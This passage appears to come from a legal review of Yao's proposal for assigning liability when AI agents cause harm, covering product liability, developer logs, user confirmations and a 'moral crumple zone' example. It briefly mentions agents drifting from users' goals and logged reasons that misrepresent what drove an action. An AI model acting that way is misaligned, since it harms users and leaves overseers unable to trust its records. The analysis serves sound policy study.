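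The comparison with contractors has a weakness, though, because software can't be sued, while a human contractor who does damage usually can be, as can an employee who was acting for their own purposes rather than the employer's. Yao therefore moves the liability to the developer, which may be good policy but doesn't follow from the rule about contractors. When an agent drifts completely away from the user's goals, Yao relies on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless.

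Ordinary product liability is also simpler for victims who shared no plan with the machine, because a defect is easier to prove than what someone else believed. In *Benavides*, the victims, Benavides and Angulo, had no plan with the car, and the jury divided fault between the driver, McGee, and the manufacturer without deciding whether McGee thought he shared one. Product liability also depends less on a log that the developer controls. Yao recognises that this control creates a conflict of interest and proposes that courts count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them. Even a complete log may mislead, because the reasons an agent records are not always what produced its action.

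Yao's approach is more useful when the harm is financial, because American product liability generally covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses such as a lost client or an unwanted sponsorship. It also gives courts a practical way to recognise a badly designed agent, since a jury can more easily see whether the agent asked before committing someone to a large payment than judge the inner workings of a language model. Yao would require developers to build in such confirmations, show users how uncertain the agent's advice is, check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs.

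Yao acknowledges that none of this has been tested against real court decisions. People may also get used to clicking through the confirmations. The man who had ninety seconds to approve fourteen changes would leave a clear record of his consent, and a court that looked only at the click would make him a moral crumple zone. Yao's standard requires a meaningful chance to review high-risk actions, so the court should also look at what the screen showed him and how long he had to read it.
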